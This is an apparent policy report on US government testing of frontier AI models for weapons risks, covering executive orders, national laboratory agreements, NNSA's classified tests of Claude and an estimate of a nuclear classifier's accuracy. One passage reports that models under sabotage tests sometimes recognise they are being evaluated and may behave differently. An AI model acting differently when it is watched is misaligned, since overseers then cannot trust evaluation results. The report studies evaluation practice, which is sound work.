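The order is ambiguous about the NSA director's role. The words "such a determination" come directly after a sentence about setting the threshold, so they could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or both. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for clients, interprets the order to mean that the director decides on individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director does both, and objects that nobody outside the agency could then catch its mistakes.

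The Federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint government-sponsored research centres as independent assessors. Its examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have ties to the agencies in the order. It names none of the Department of Energy's laboratories, which is sensible for a test of hacking because the nuclear laboratories' rarest knowledge would be of little use.

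The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, who receive the model before the public does, so the government may see a model well over a month before ordinary customers do.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. But Levi and colleagues warn that companies which stay out may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to other developers' models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that from June to August the reviews ran informally, with no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that developers probably thought resisting would hurt them more than complying. In that period the government used an export-control order to shut off Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. A company that saw this might well treat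 a voluntary request as closer to an instruction.

### What the order leaves unassigned

The benchmark measures only cyber capability. The order does not name the Department of Energy. The three lead departments must work with "other agencies, as appropriate", so they could ask NNSA or a national laboratory for help, but they don't have to.

A model that is excellent at planning biology experiments but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, so the order would give the government no early access to it, however useful it might be to someone growing a pathogen. A model that crossed the threshold would reach the government in time for nuclear or biological tests as well. But access comes with conditions on how the government may use the model, and a developer that had agreed to a cyber review could reasonably object if officials used it for something else.

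The table compares Biden's assignments with the published position in December 2026.

| Field | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Published position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | The Department of Energy leads, mainly through NNSA | No presidential order assigns it. The Department of Energy leads under its agreement with Commerce |
| Biological and chemical | The AI Safety Institute leads unclassified tests. Three agencies plan classified ones | CAISSI leads unclassified tests under the Action Plan and its own agreements. No presidential order assigns classified ones |
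| Cyber | The institute leads unclassified tests and the NSA runs classified ones | The NSA director decides under Executive Order 14409. CAISSI also tests under its agreements |

Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, wants the government to widen the definition of a covered frontier model. He argues in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O’Brien) that a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities should also count towards meeting the definition. Otherwise, he warns, the government may not see other dangers before they materialise.

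No published instruction now requires NNSA to evaluate any AI model, although the Department of Energy still describes itself as the leader in testing models for nuclear risks. Biden's memorandum required NNSA to evaluate a model within 30 days of receiving it and report its findings to the President. The administration could reply, with some justification, that hacking was the urgent problem in mid-2026 and that NNSA already handled nuclear testing.

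Bearman's proposal would also be difficult to carry out because the NSA director, who decides which models the order covers, has no special competence in warhead design or virology. A wider definition would need the Department of Energy to judge the nuclear part, and probably CAISI or the health agencies to help with the biology. The order would then look much more like the memorandum that Trump rescinded.

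### August to December 2026

The administration met the order's deadline for the voluntary framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A White House official confirmed this to reporters and announced a meeting with companies, but gave no details of the framework's contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot confirm that it is limited to cyber capability, as the order is.

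The framework is known only through leaks. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, relays an Axios report based on three sources. They said that the government would examine models in secure environments and that the framework exempts open-source models. The exemption should matter less for nuclear testing than it appears, because once a model is available for anyone to download, the Department of Energy can copy it onto a classified computer and test it there without asking the developer. However, the Department can't test the model this way before its public release.

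In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the practices address significant actions that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) take without being instructed to. Weapons-relevant evaluation addresses a different problem, in which a model complies with a person's dangerous request.

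Biology returned to the White House's agenda in October, when Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to advise him on AI. The group's subjects include biosecurity, and it has 120 days to report, which puts the report in early 2027 (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). At its first meeting, the group asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to examine three areas of risk, including "biosecurity and dual-use applications" (RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). The report could recommend a new assignment for biological testing, but for now the group is studying the risk and has not ordered anyone to test a model.

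The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't fill the gap either. It is voluntary and concerns how the companies that signed it police themselves. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the signatories set dates for carrying it out at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

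None of the reported terms mentions government testing, the national laboratories or weapons. An auditor could ask whether a company has had its models tested for nuclear risk, but could not do the classified part of the testing.

### Bills in Congress

A law could give the Department of Energy a duty that the next president couldn't cancel by executive order. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed such a law in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the department to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and supply information about their models on request. They could not release a model without complying, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they did.

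Developers currently choose whether to be tested, and the department has no published order to test them. The bill would reverse this arrangement. It would also cover subjects well beyond nuclear weapons, such as loss of control over AI systems, on which the department can claim less special expertise than it can on warheads.

The bill does not appear to have advanced since its introduction. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed mandatory pre-release testing as an option for Congress to consider. It also mentioned the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before release, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. De Mooy adds an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department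 to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Neither account mentions a standing Department of Energy programme in any of these three proposals.

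## The agreement, the money and the rights to the results

Because testing is voluntary, the developer and the government have to agree on the terms of each test. Their agreement settles who pays, who owns what comes out of the work and how long the results can stay private. A developer that hires a national laboratory usually has more control over the results than one that joins it as a research partner.

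### Joint research

The standard form for joint research is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress allowed government-run laboratories to sign these agreements in 1986 and contractor-run laboratories in 1989. Both sides contribute resources such as staff, equipment or intellectual property. The company can also contribute money, but the laboratory can't pay the company. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois has told prospective partners that they may share the cost or pay all of it. In a test of a chatbot, the developer might supply the model and an engineer's time while the laboratory supplied biologists and laboratory space, with neither side paying the other.

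Each party keeps the inventions it makes, according to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, an archived guide for companies. The company can also choose an exclusive licence to inventions that laboratory employees make or help to make, within a field of use agreed in advance, though it may have to pay reasonable compensation. The government normally keeps a licence too. A designated NNSA official can waive that licence for an NNSA laboratory, according to OpenJurist's copy of *15 USC 3710a*.

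An exclusive licence makes sense for a company that has to recover the cost of developing a product. But if laboratory scientists invented a better way to detect dangerous conversations, an exclusive licence could let one developer stop its competitors from using it. The parties can prevent this by defining the field of use narrowly or by making licences for safeguards non-exclusive.

The results of a CRADA have usually been eligible for protection from disclosure for up to five years. The Department of Energy's August 2026 order, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, lets the laboratory and the company request up to 30 years. They must explain in writing why the information could need that long to reach commercial use, and a federal contracting officer and the department's patent lawyers must accept the explanation. A set of test questions or a filter might qualify, but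 the longer protection would be harder to justify for a finding that a chatbot gives dangerous help, since nobody is trying to bring that finding to market.

Information the company brings to the partnership has separate protection. If the company marks it as proprietary, laboratory staff must keep it confidential, and some of it may be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

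### Paid work, user agreements and memoranda

A company can instead hire a laboratory through a Strategic Partnership Project, which the department formerly called Work for Others. Federal purchasing rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *970.1707-3 Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects*, require the company to pay the full cost of the work. The government may add an administrative charge of up to 3%. In return, the company keeps the intellectual property and the data rights, ExecutiveGov reported.

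Those data rights are more troubling in a safety test than in most paid research. If a developer pays for a test of its chatbot and keeps the results secret, the public could remain unaware of a danger unless the contract gives the laboratory a right to publish or to warn someone. By contrast, a manufacturer that keeps the results of a test of a new alloy secret mainly affects its own business.

User agreements give outside researchers access to equipment that only a laboratory has, such as a powerful X-ray source. Researchers who plan to publish usually pay nothing, while companies doing proprietary work pay the full cost and can keep their data. This form would suit a developer that wanted its own staff to run an experiment on a laboratory's equipment, but it is a poor fit for a weapons-relevant evaluation because the developer mainly needs the laboratory's experts.

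A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do and usually transfers no money. The 2024 memorandum between the Departments of Energy and Commerce is an example. A developer and a laboratory could use one to announce a plan for testing, but they would normally need another agreement before exchanging valuable property.

| Agreement | Who pays | Who owns inventions | How long results can stay private | Who approves |
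|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | Either side or both, but the laboratory can't pay the company | Each party owns its own, and the company can license the laboratory's | Usually up to 5 years, or up to 30 on request | Federal contracting officer, or the laboratory within limits set in advance |
| Strategic Partnership Project | The company, in full | Usually the company | No fixed limit in the department's order | Same as for a CRADA |
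| User agreement | Often nobody for open research, the company for proprietary work | Usually the user | Proprietary data can stay private, while open research is meant for publication | Usually the laboratory, on a standard form |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually no money moves | Left to a later agreement | Left to a later agreement | The officials who sign it |

### Approval inside the department

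The contractor that runs a laboratory negotiates a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) but can't always approve it alone. It normally sends the agreement to a contracting officer, the federal official responsible for the laboratory's contract, with a statement of the project's purpose, scope, responsibilities and funding. If the contracting officer approves a "master scope of work" in advance, the contractor can approve individual projects within it and report them afterwards.

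Classified work can use this faster route only if the federal official in charge of security specifically approves it. The department's intelligence office must approve any project for an intelligence-related programme. A laboratory might therefore be able to approve a low-risk study of ordinary biology on its own, but it would need federal permission to test a chatbot against Restricted Data.

The Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) applies the same approval rules to paid work. Under both orders, the contractor must normally have the company promise to cover general and product liability claims arising from the agreement. The contractor can omit this promise for some low-risk work, such as non-commercial research meant for the public domain.

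Companies that want a quicker agreement have also been able to use the Department of Energy's *Model Short Form CRADA* (2016). The department approved its wording in advance, and the parties must adopt it as written, except for minor changes that a field office can allow. A developer that wanted special terms for the custody of its model would probably have to negotiate a longer agreement.

The partnerships that began in 2024 started under earlier versions of the August 2026 orders. An order binds a contractor only through the laboratory's contract. The contract for Fermilab, the particle-physics laboratory, incorporated the new orders on CRADAs and Strategic Partnership Projects on 18 August.

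### Federally funded research centres

Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories are federally funded research and development centres. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run. These centres do long-term work that government staff and ordinary contractors can't do as well. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for purchasing, gives the centres access to more government and supplier data than a normal contractor sees, including sensitive and proprietary data.

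In return, the centres must disclose their affairs fully to the agency that sponsors them, and they are not supposed to use their privileged access to compete with private firms. They can work for outsiders when the private sector can't provide the same service. The Department of Energy likewise bars paid projects that would put a laboratory in direct competition with American companies. If a foundation invited bids to test chatbots, for example, Los Alamos could not bid against a private evaluator.

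The ban on competing with private firms restricts nuclear evaluations less than much of the biological work. No private firm sells a comparison between a chatbot's answers and classified warhead designs. But SecureBio already writes and runs virology tests, and a laboratory that offered the same tests for a fee would have trouble showing that it wasn't competing. The CRADA order doesn't repeat the ban, so a laboratory has more freedom to do biological work if it joins a developer as a research partner.

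Both the rules and the laboratories' accounts support the claim that the laboratories are freer of commercial interest than private testing firms. Los Alamos's work for sponsors outside the Department of Energy came to $278 million in the 2025 fiscal year, about 7% of its costs, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security accounted for $107 million of this. All other outside sponsors, including federal agencies as well as companies, accounted for about 4% of the laboratory's costs, compared with about 3% at Livermore and 1% at Sandia. None of the three would be in financial trouble if it lost an AI developer's business.

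The laboratories still have some commercial interest. They can earn royalties from inventions made under a CRADA, and the statute lets them pass some of that money to the inventors. The private organisations that run them may want to show the government that their laboratory attracts important partners. The laboratories also want access to the best models, which only a few companies can provide.

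### Who paid for the Los Alamos study

OpenAI did not pay for the ChatGPT study, according to the funding statement in the paper by Romero-Severson and colleagues. The money came from Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), Los Alamos's fund for research of its own choosing, under project number 20250639DI. A laboratory fellowship also supported Romero-Severson. OpenAI supplied access to ChatGPT, and two of its employees gave technical help. The researchers declared no other financial, personal or professional conflicts of interest.

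Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes a similar division of labour. OpenAI provided the models and "insights into their functionality", and the laboratory contributed technical expertise and experimental design. OpenAI therefore had less influence than a sponsor that paid for the study and owned its data, but it had some, because the researchers couldn't have carried out their plan without the model.

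The authors declared their own interests but not the laboratory's. Los Alamos had agreed to install OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer before the paper appeared. That agreement is relevant to judging the study's independence, though it doesn't show that anyone softened the findings.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report* lists project 20250639DI as "Artificial Intelligence for Mission: Test, Evaluation, and Risk", led by Earl Lawrence. The project covers AI in materials science, energy and physics as well as biosecurity, so the ChatGPT study was probably only one part of it. One stated aim is to make Los Alamos a leader in evaluating AI. This gives the laboratory another institutional interest, which is to show that its tests are worth doing, whatever the results for a particular model.

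"DI" stands for Director's Initiative, a type of project that senior managers propose to meet the laboratory's priorities. Specialists review the technical quality of each proposal, but proposals don't have to compete against each other. Nineteen such projects shared $49 million in the 2025 fiscal year, an average of about $2.6 million each. The ChatGPT study may have cost more or less than that.

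Neither the paper nor the laboratory's 2025 account names the type of agreement with OpenAI. The exchange they describe looks most like a CRADA, in which each side contributes resources and the laboratory can bear its own costs. It doesn't look like a Strategic Partnership Project, which would have required OpenAI to reimburse Los Alamos in full. A less formal arrangement is also possible, since the laboratory mainly needed access to a commercial product and some advice on using it.

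Anthropic's work with NNSA may have needed a different kind of agreement, because NNSA is a federal agency. The department's orders on CRADAs and paid projects cover agreements made at its laboratories and other facilities. If NNSA made the agreement itself, it could have assigned the testing to laboratory staff under its existing management contracts, and no laboratory would have needed its own agreement with Anthropic.

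### Where the laboratory's fund gets its money

Los Alamos pays for its research fund with an overhead charge on the cost of nearly all its work. In the 2025 fiscal year the rate was 5.54%. The charge raised $227 million for 443 projects, according to the Department of Energy. By law the rate at the three weapons laboratories must be between 5% and 7%.

Most of the fund comes from public money for nuclear weapons and related security work. NNSA's programmes made up about 87% of the costs on which Los Alamos calculated the charge. Outside sponsors also pay the charge, so a company that hires the laboratory for one project helps to fund unrelated research, though company money can only be a small share of the fund.

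The fund lets a laboratory's director start a study of chatbots without waiting for an order from the White House or a budget line from Congress, which may help explain why the ChatGPT study outlasted Biden's executive order. Congress wants the laboratories to use the fund to explore new ideas and keep talented scientists, and it requires the spending to support national security.

Some members of Congress have found this freedom excessive. In a report on the 2004 budget, the House Appropriations Committee complained that the laboratories were charging a "tax" on every programme and mixing defence money with other funds. The department asked other agencies to confirm that the research was consistent with the laws granting their money. Only a little more than half of these agencies told the committee's investigators that they could reliably confirm this, but most signed anyway because they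 saw no real alternative.

Federal supervision of individual projects has since become lighter. In March 2026 the Department of Energy still told Congress that it reviewed each proposed project before work began. Its *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), issued in August, no longer requires the local federal office to agree to each project. The office approves the programme as a whole and holds the laboratory to its plan. A future study with an AI developer could therefore be funded without a separate federal decision, although a CRADA with the developer would still need approval under its own rules.

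### What an agreement for a weapons-relevant test must settle

The department's orders cover ownership, liability and secrecy in general terms. Testing an AI model raises further questions that the parties need to answer before they start.

The agreement should give the model's exact version, the tools it can use and whether the developer has switched off its refusals. A name such as "ChatGPT" isn't enough, because the developer can change the model behind it at any time. The parties also need a rule for new versions. The Los Alamos team, for example, started with a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, then used o1 for the final study.

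Where the model runs is harder to settle. If it stays on the developer's computers, the laboratory can't send it questions that contain Restricted Data. If the laboratory copies the model onto a classified computer, the developer has to trust the government with its most valuable property. The developer will want to know who can use the copy, whether they can retrain it and when they must delete it. It probably won't get the copy back, because any computer or disk that has held nuclear secrets has to stay under government control.

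Testing the model's knowledge doesn't require customers' conversations, but if the partners go on to build a safeguard, they may want to check it against real ones. The agreement should specify whether government staff can see them. It should also cover the testers' own conversations with the model, because the developer normally keeps records of what people type and could use them to train its next model. That model would then have been trained on the questions before the next test.

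Classification review can override anything the parties agree, because a contract can't authorise the release of Restricted Data. The parties can decide in advance who will review the results, how quickly, and what the developer will receive if the details are classified. Before it commits staff and computers to the test, the developer should know that it may get only a general verdict.

The agreement needs a separate clause on the right to publish. Partners in a CRADA typically give each other 30 days to review a paper before publication, which is enough time to remove a trade secret. A clause that let the developer block a paper for any reason would make favourable results more likely to reach the public than unfavourable ones. The department also expects a final technical report on every CRADA and every project paid for by LDRD. These reports go to its Office of Scientific and Technical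 Information, which may have to withhold from the public any that contain classified or proprietary information.

The parties must decide what to do if the model gives serious help with a weapon. The CRADA order has no procedure for a laboratory that discovers its partner's product is dangerous. Laboratory scientists would presumably tell their superiors, but they might be unable to explain the problem to a developer whose staff lack clearances. The agreement can name a cleared person at the company and set a deadline for warning them. It can also include an unclassified message that reveals nothing about the weapon, such as a request to delay the release until the two sides meet. The laboratory has no power to stop a release, so the developer would have to promise in advance to act on the message.

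## Testing a model against classified nuclear knowledge

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began questioning Claude 3 Sonnet on a computer system approved for Top Secret information. Axios reported that Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. Wendin Smith of NNSA described testing whether AI could produce "nuclear or radiological risks", so the work covered more than bombs.

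Almost everything publicly known about the tests comes from short statements by Anthropic, which give different start dates for the partnership. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that the partnership had started in April 2024, but its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 dates the formal partnership to February 2024. The two sides may have made an agreement in February and begun testing in April. Neither appears to have published the questions or Claude's answers.

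### Why the model goes to the secrets

A trained model is a large file of numbers, and a copy of it works the same way on any suitable computer. Anthropic can therefore give the government a copy to run on a classified system under government control and delete afterward. Testing the model at Anthropic would mean teaching more people how nuclear weapons work, and the government could not undo that once the test was over.

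The conversations also have to stay on a classified system, because both the questions and Claude's answers could contain Restricted Data, even if the model only combined published facts. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

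A drawback of classified testing is that the copy of Claude NNSA tests may differ from what the public uses. Anthropic's customers use Claude with filters, monitoring and search tools around it, which the company can change at any time. Unless someone rebuilds these inside the classified system, NNSA is testing the model without them. Classified networks also normally have no connection to the open internet, so testers may get less from Claude than a customer who can have it search the web.

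### The steps of a classified test

An agency running such a test has to make several choices, roughly in the order below. The last column gives what Anthropic and Axios have made public about NNSA's tests of Claude.

| Step | Choice | NNSA's tests of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Install a model | A version with safeguards, one without, or both | Documented: Claude 3 Sonnet, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Not public: whether the safeguards were on |
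| Choose the questioners | Weapons specialists, or people without that knowledge | Documented: NNSA staff. Not public: how many, and what they asked |
| Set a baseline | Open literature, a search engine or an earlier model | Not public |
| Judge severity | How much help, and for whom | Not public |
| Report to the developer | Full conversations, scores or a general verdict | Documented: "high-level metrics and guidance" |
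| Test the next model | Before its release, after it, or only if it is more capable | Documented: tests of successive models. Not public: the schedule |

Testers first choose whether to test the model with its safeguards in place, to see what an ordinary customer could get from it, or without them, to see what someone could get by breaking the safeguards or stealing the model. Testing both versions shows how much of the danger the safeguards remove.

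Anthropic ran its own biological tests of Opus 4.5 on versions with and without safety training, and it calls the latter "helpful-only". It also ran the automated tests on several copies saved at different stages of training and reported the highest score. By September 2026 the company was giving outside evaluators versions with safety training, without it, or both, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These two are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable 5.1, while vetted customers can get Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions. A tester would therefore also have to decide whether to imitate the public or vetted customers.

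### What counts as help

Much about nuclear weapons is already published, and an answer that repeats it adds little, so testers have to measure uplift against a baseline. For its tests on Opus 4.5, Anthropic used as its baseline what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, when it first published its policy on severe risks.

Comparing each new model with the tools available on a fixed date shows how much help AI has added since then. Suppose a weapons project involves 100 technical problems, and a graduate student could solve 20 of them with the tools of 2023, 30 with last year's chatbot and 40 with this year's. This year's chatbot adds 10 compared with last year's and 20 compared with the 2023 tools. A tester who always compared a model with its immediate predecessor could report a small increase every year while the total became large.

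Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so Anthropic's nuclear classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets (AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*). If she is right, the testing that led to the classifier was also largely unnecessary.

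Her argument is good reason to expect that Claude can't recite a classified design. But Phillips had no access to secrets either, and the government still thought his work worth classifying. A model can also help without revealing any secret, for example by explaining a textbook or saving someone months of reading. A tester who only checked Claude's answers for classified facts would miss this help.

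### Judging severity and reporting back

Under the policy that applied to Opus 4.5, Anthropic had two thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It crossed the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. An answer about warhead design would probably be more useful to a state programme than to someone with a science degree. NNSA may use a different scale.

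Anthropic relied on partners to assess nuclear risk, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its scaling policy, decided which thresholds a model had crossed. They concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the higher threshold. The published explanation is about biology, so readers can't tell what part NNSA's findings played in the decision.

The two executives may have had little nuclear evidence to rely on. NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive information. A metric might be the share of conversations that worried the testers, and guidance might be advice to be more careful with a certain subject. Anthropic could act on either, but it couldn't repeat the test or check whether NNSA had judged an answer correctly.

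The limit also affects anyone who learns about the tests through Anthropic. In 2024 the company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could do their own testing, but it can share only what NNSA has released to it. The most useful information it has received may be the list of warning signs on which the classifier is based. NNSA wrote the list so that people without access to classified information could use it.

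### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's system cards

In a short section of the November 2025 card for Opus 4.5, headed "On radiological and nuclear risks", Anthropic states that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests itself, names NNSA as its partner and explains that it does not publish the results. The section describes a continuing arrangement to evaluate "our AI models", but doesn't specify whether NNSA had tested Opus 4.5 or whether it had finished before the release. Anthropic gave more detail about sabotage testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested a pre-release version of the model for eight days beginning on 13 November.

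Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 still has a nuclear section under the same heading, and it takes up less than a page. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together in its conclusions (Anthropic).

The cards changed after Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, also in February. In April, the company published the first card under the new policy, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. The new weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the card no longer has a section on nuclear risk. In an orientation for readers of its earlier cards, Anthropic explains several changes of terminology and emphasis, but not the reduction from four kinds of weapon to two. In its first Risk Report under the policy,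 which covers all its models, Anthropic said it was concentrating on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

Chemical and biological weapons remain the only weapons of mass destruction in the risk summaries of three later cards: Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's online summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 likewise mentions only chemical and biological protections (Anthropic).

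Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, "including government organizations", to test for several dangers, including nuclear and radiological risks, and said that it had taken the results into account. But the company did not give a nuclear result or identify the organisations in that passage, so the testers could have come from NNSA, another American agency or a foreign government.

The new policy also has a threshold for AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers, and Anthropic gives weapons development as one example of such research. A model could considerably help someone build a nuclear weapon and still be far below that threshold.

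The new policy is a simpler explanation for the missing section than the dispute with the Trump administration, because Anthropic reorganised its risk assessments around the new thresholds. The administration's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products also came in February 2026. The change doesn't show that NNSA has stopped testing Claude, but readers have lost a regular public statement that the testing was going on.

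### What an expert's results say about a novice

NNSA's staff know which questions matter and can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If Claude gave three contradictory answers, an expert could pick the correct one and build the next question on it, while a novice might pick a wrong one and waste a year. Experts who are alarmed by their own conversations with Claude may therefore overestimate the danger from people who know much less.

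Anthropic has seen a similar gap in biology. When it tested Mythos Preview, it asked people with biology doctorates to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Leading experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model mainly multiplies the abilities people already have.

Experts can also underestimate a model. They may dismiss an explanation as elementary because they learned the material decades ago, although it would save a beginner weeks. An uplift study with novices would be a useful check. The novices would need security clearances for a nuclear test, but the government could look for them among cleared employees who have never worked on weapon design.

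### Refusals, poor questions and models that notice a test

If NNSA tested a version of Claude with its safeguards on, a refusal would show only that the safeguards had worked on that occasion. The model might still have the knowledge, and somebody else might get it by rewording the request. Testers can avoid this problem by using a helpful-only version, but the public doesn't know which version NNSA tested.

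A model that complies with testers' requests can still appear weaker than it is if they don't know how to draw out its full capabilities. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic calls this task "challenging and error-prone" even for researchers with long experience of language models. Nuclear specialists who were new to chatbots in 2024 probably found it no easier.

The type of task matters too. Opus 5 did about as well as an earlier model, Mythos 5, on Anthropic's automated biology tests. The company then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. This was a small experiment, but it suggests that short tests can give a poor idea of how a model will do on a long project, such as making a weapon.

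Models sometimes also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. In the British institute's sabotage tests, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. Both rates were about half those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the institute still warned that the problem complicated its results. A series of expert questions about warheads would probably look even less like ordinary use.

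### New models make old results less useful

NNSA's pilot programme was due to cover two models in about ten months. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic published at least seven system cards for new models. Specialists who spent months on each model would fall further behind.

Timing was already a problem in the pilot. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and NNSA had until February 2025 to test it. If the testers had found something serious at the end of that period, the model would already have been public for about eight months.

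Anthropic saves time on biology evaluations by testing a model less if it is no more capable than the company's best existing models. It ran only automated tests on Opus 5, for example, with no expert red-teaming or human uplift trials. NNSA could similarly test the strongest model thoroughly and assume that weaker ones pose no greater risk.

A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in one subject, so the assumption isn't entirely safe. Anthropic found such differences even among versions of Opus 4.5 from different stages of training. Some did better on tests related to weapons of mass destruction, and others did better on hacking or independent work.

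A finding that a model can help with a weapon stays useful for longer than a finding that it can't. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given serious help, NNSA would have had good reason to expect the same from its successors, whereas a finding that it gave none would be very weak evidence of what Fable 5.1 can do.

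## Turning classified findings into a filter for conversations

Anthropic based its August 2025 nuclear classifier on NNSA's list of signs that a user may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. These signs should stay useful for longer than findings about a particular model, because they concern the conversation and can apply to any model.

### How NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier

Each side held information that it couldn't show the other. NNSA had classified knowledge of weapons, and Anthropic had its users' private conversations. Anthropic found this harder to deal with than the technical work. The two sides went through the following steps:

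1. NNSA wrote the list of warning signs, which it calls nuclear risk indicators, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier.
3. NNSA supplied some example prompts (a prompt is the text a user types), and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more. It meant some to be concerning and others to be benign.
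4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
6. Anthropic refined the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were invented, or "synthetic data", NNSA could look at them without reading anyone's private conversation, and Anthropic could use them to test its classifier without learning the classified reasons behind the list. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

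NNSA's checking also revealed less than grading a chatbot's answers would have. An expert who confirms only that a prompt is concerning tells the developer that someone should look at the conversation, but not why.

The method is limited because NNSA had to leave out any indicator it couldn't release. If a question would worry a weapons designer only for a classified reason, the classifier may be unable to recognise it. NNSA's specialists could correct the label on such a prompt if they came across one, but they couldn't explain the correction, so Anthropic would have to guess which other prompts it applied to.

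### The test results

In what Anthropic called preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and didn't flag any of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The classifier therefore missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the 5.2% as benign conversations that the classifier labelled harmful, and now carries a correction. The difference matters because a filter that wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless conversations would raise 52,000 false alarms in every million.

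Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of prompts of each kind, but anyone can estimate it from the three percentages. The calculations from here on are not Anthropic's. Let *p* be the share of prompts that were concerning. The classifier labelled 94.8% of those correctly and all the rest correctly, so:

0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962

This gives *p* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%, though the true share could be from about 71% to 75% because Anthropic rounded its percentages. A set of 300 prompts would then contain about 219 concerning prompts and about 81 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

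A perfect score on 81 benign prompts doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of a few percent. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of such prompts would still have about a 44% chance (0.99⁸¹) of getting all 81 right. At a false-positive rate of 3.6%, the chance would be about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the result is compatible with any rate up to about 3.6%. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts, with no errors, to lower that limit to 0.1%.
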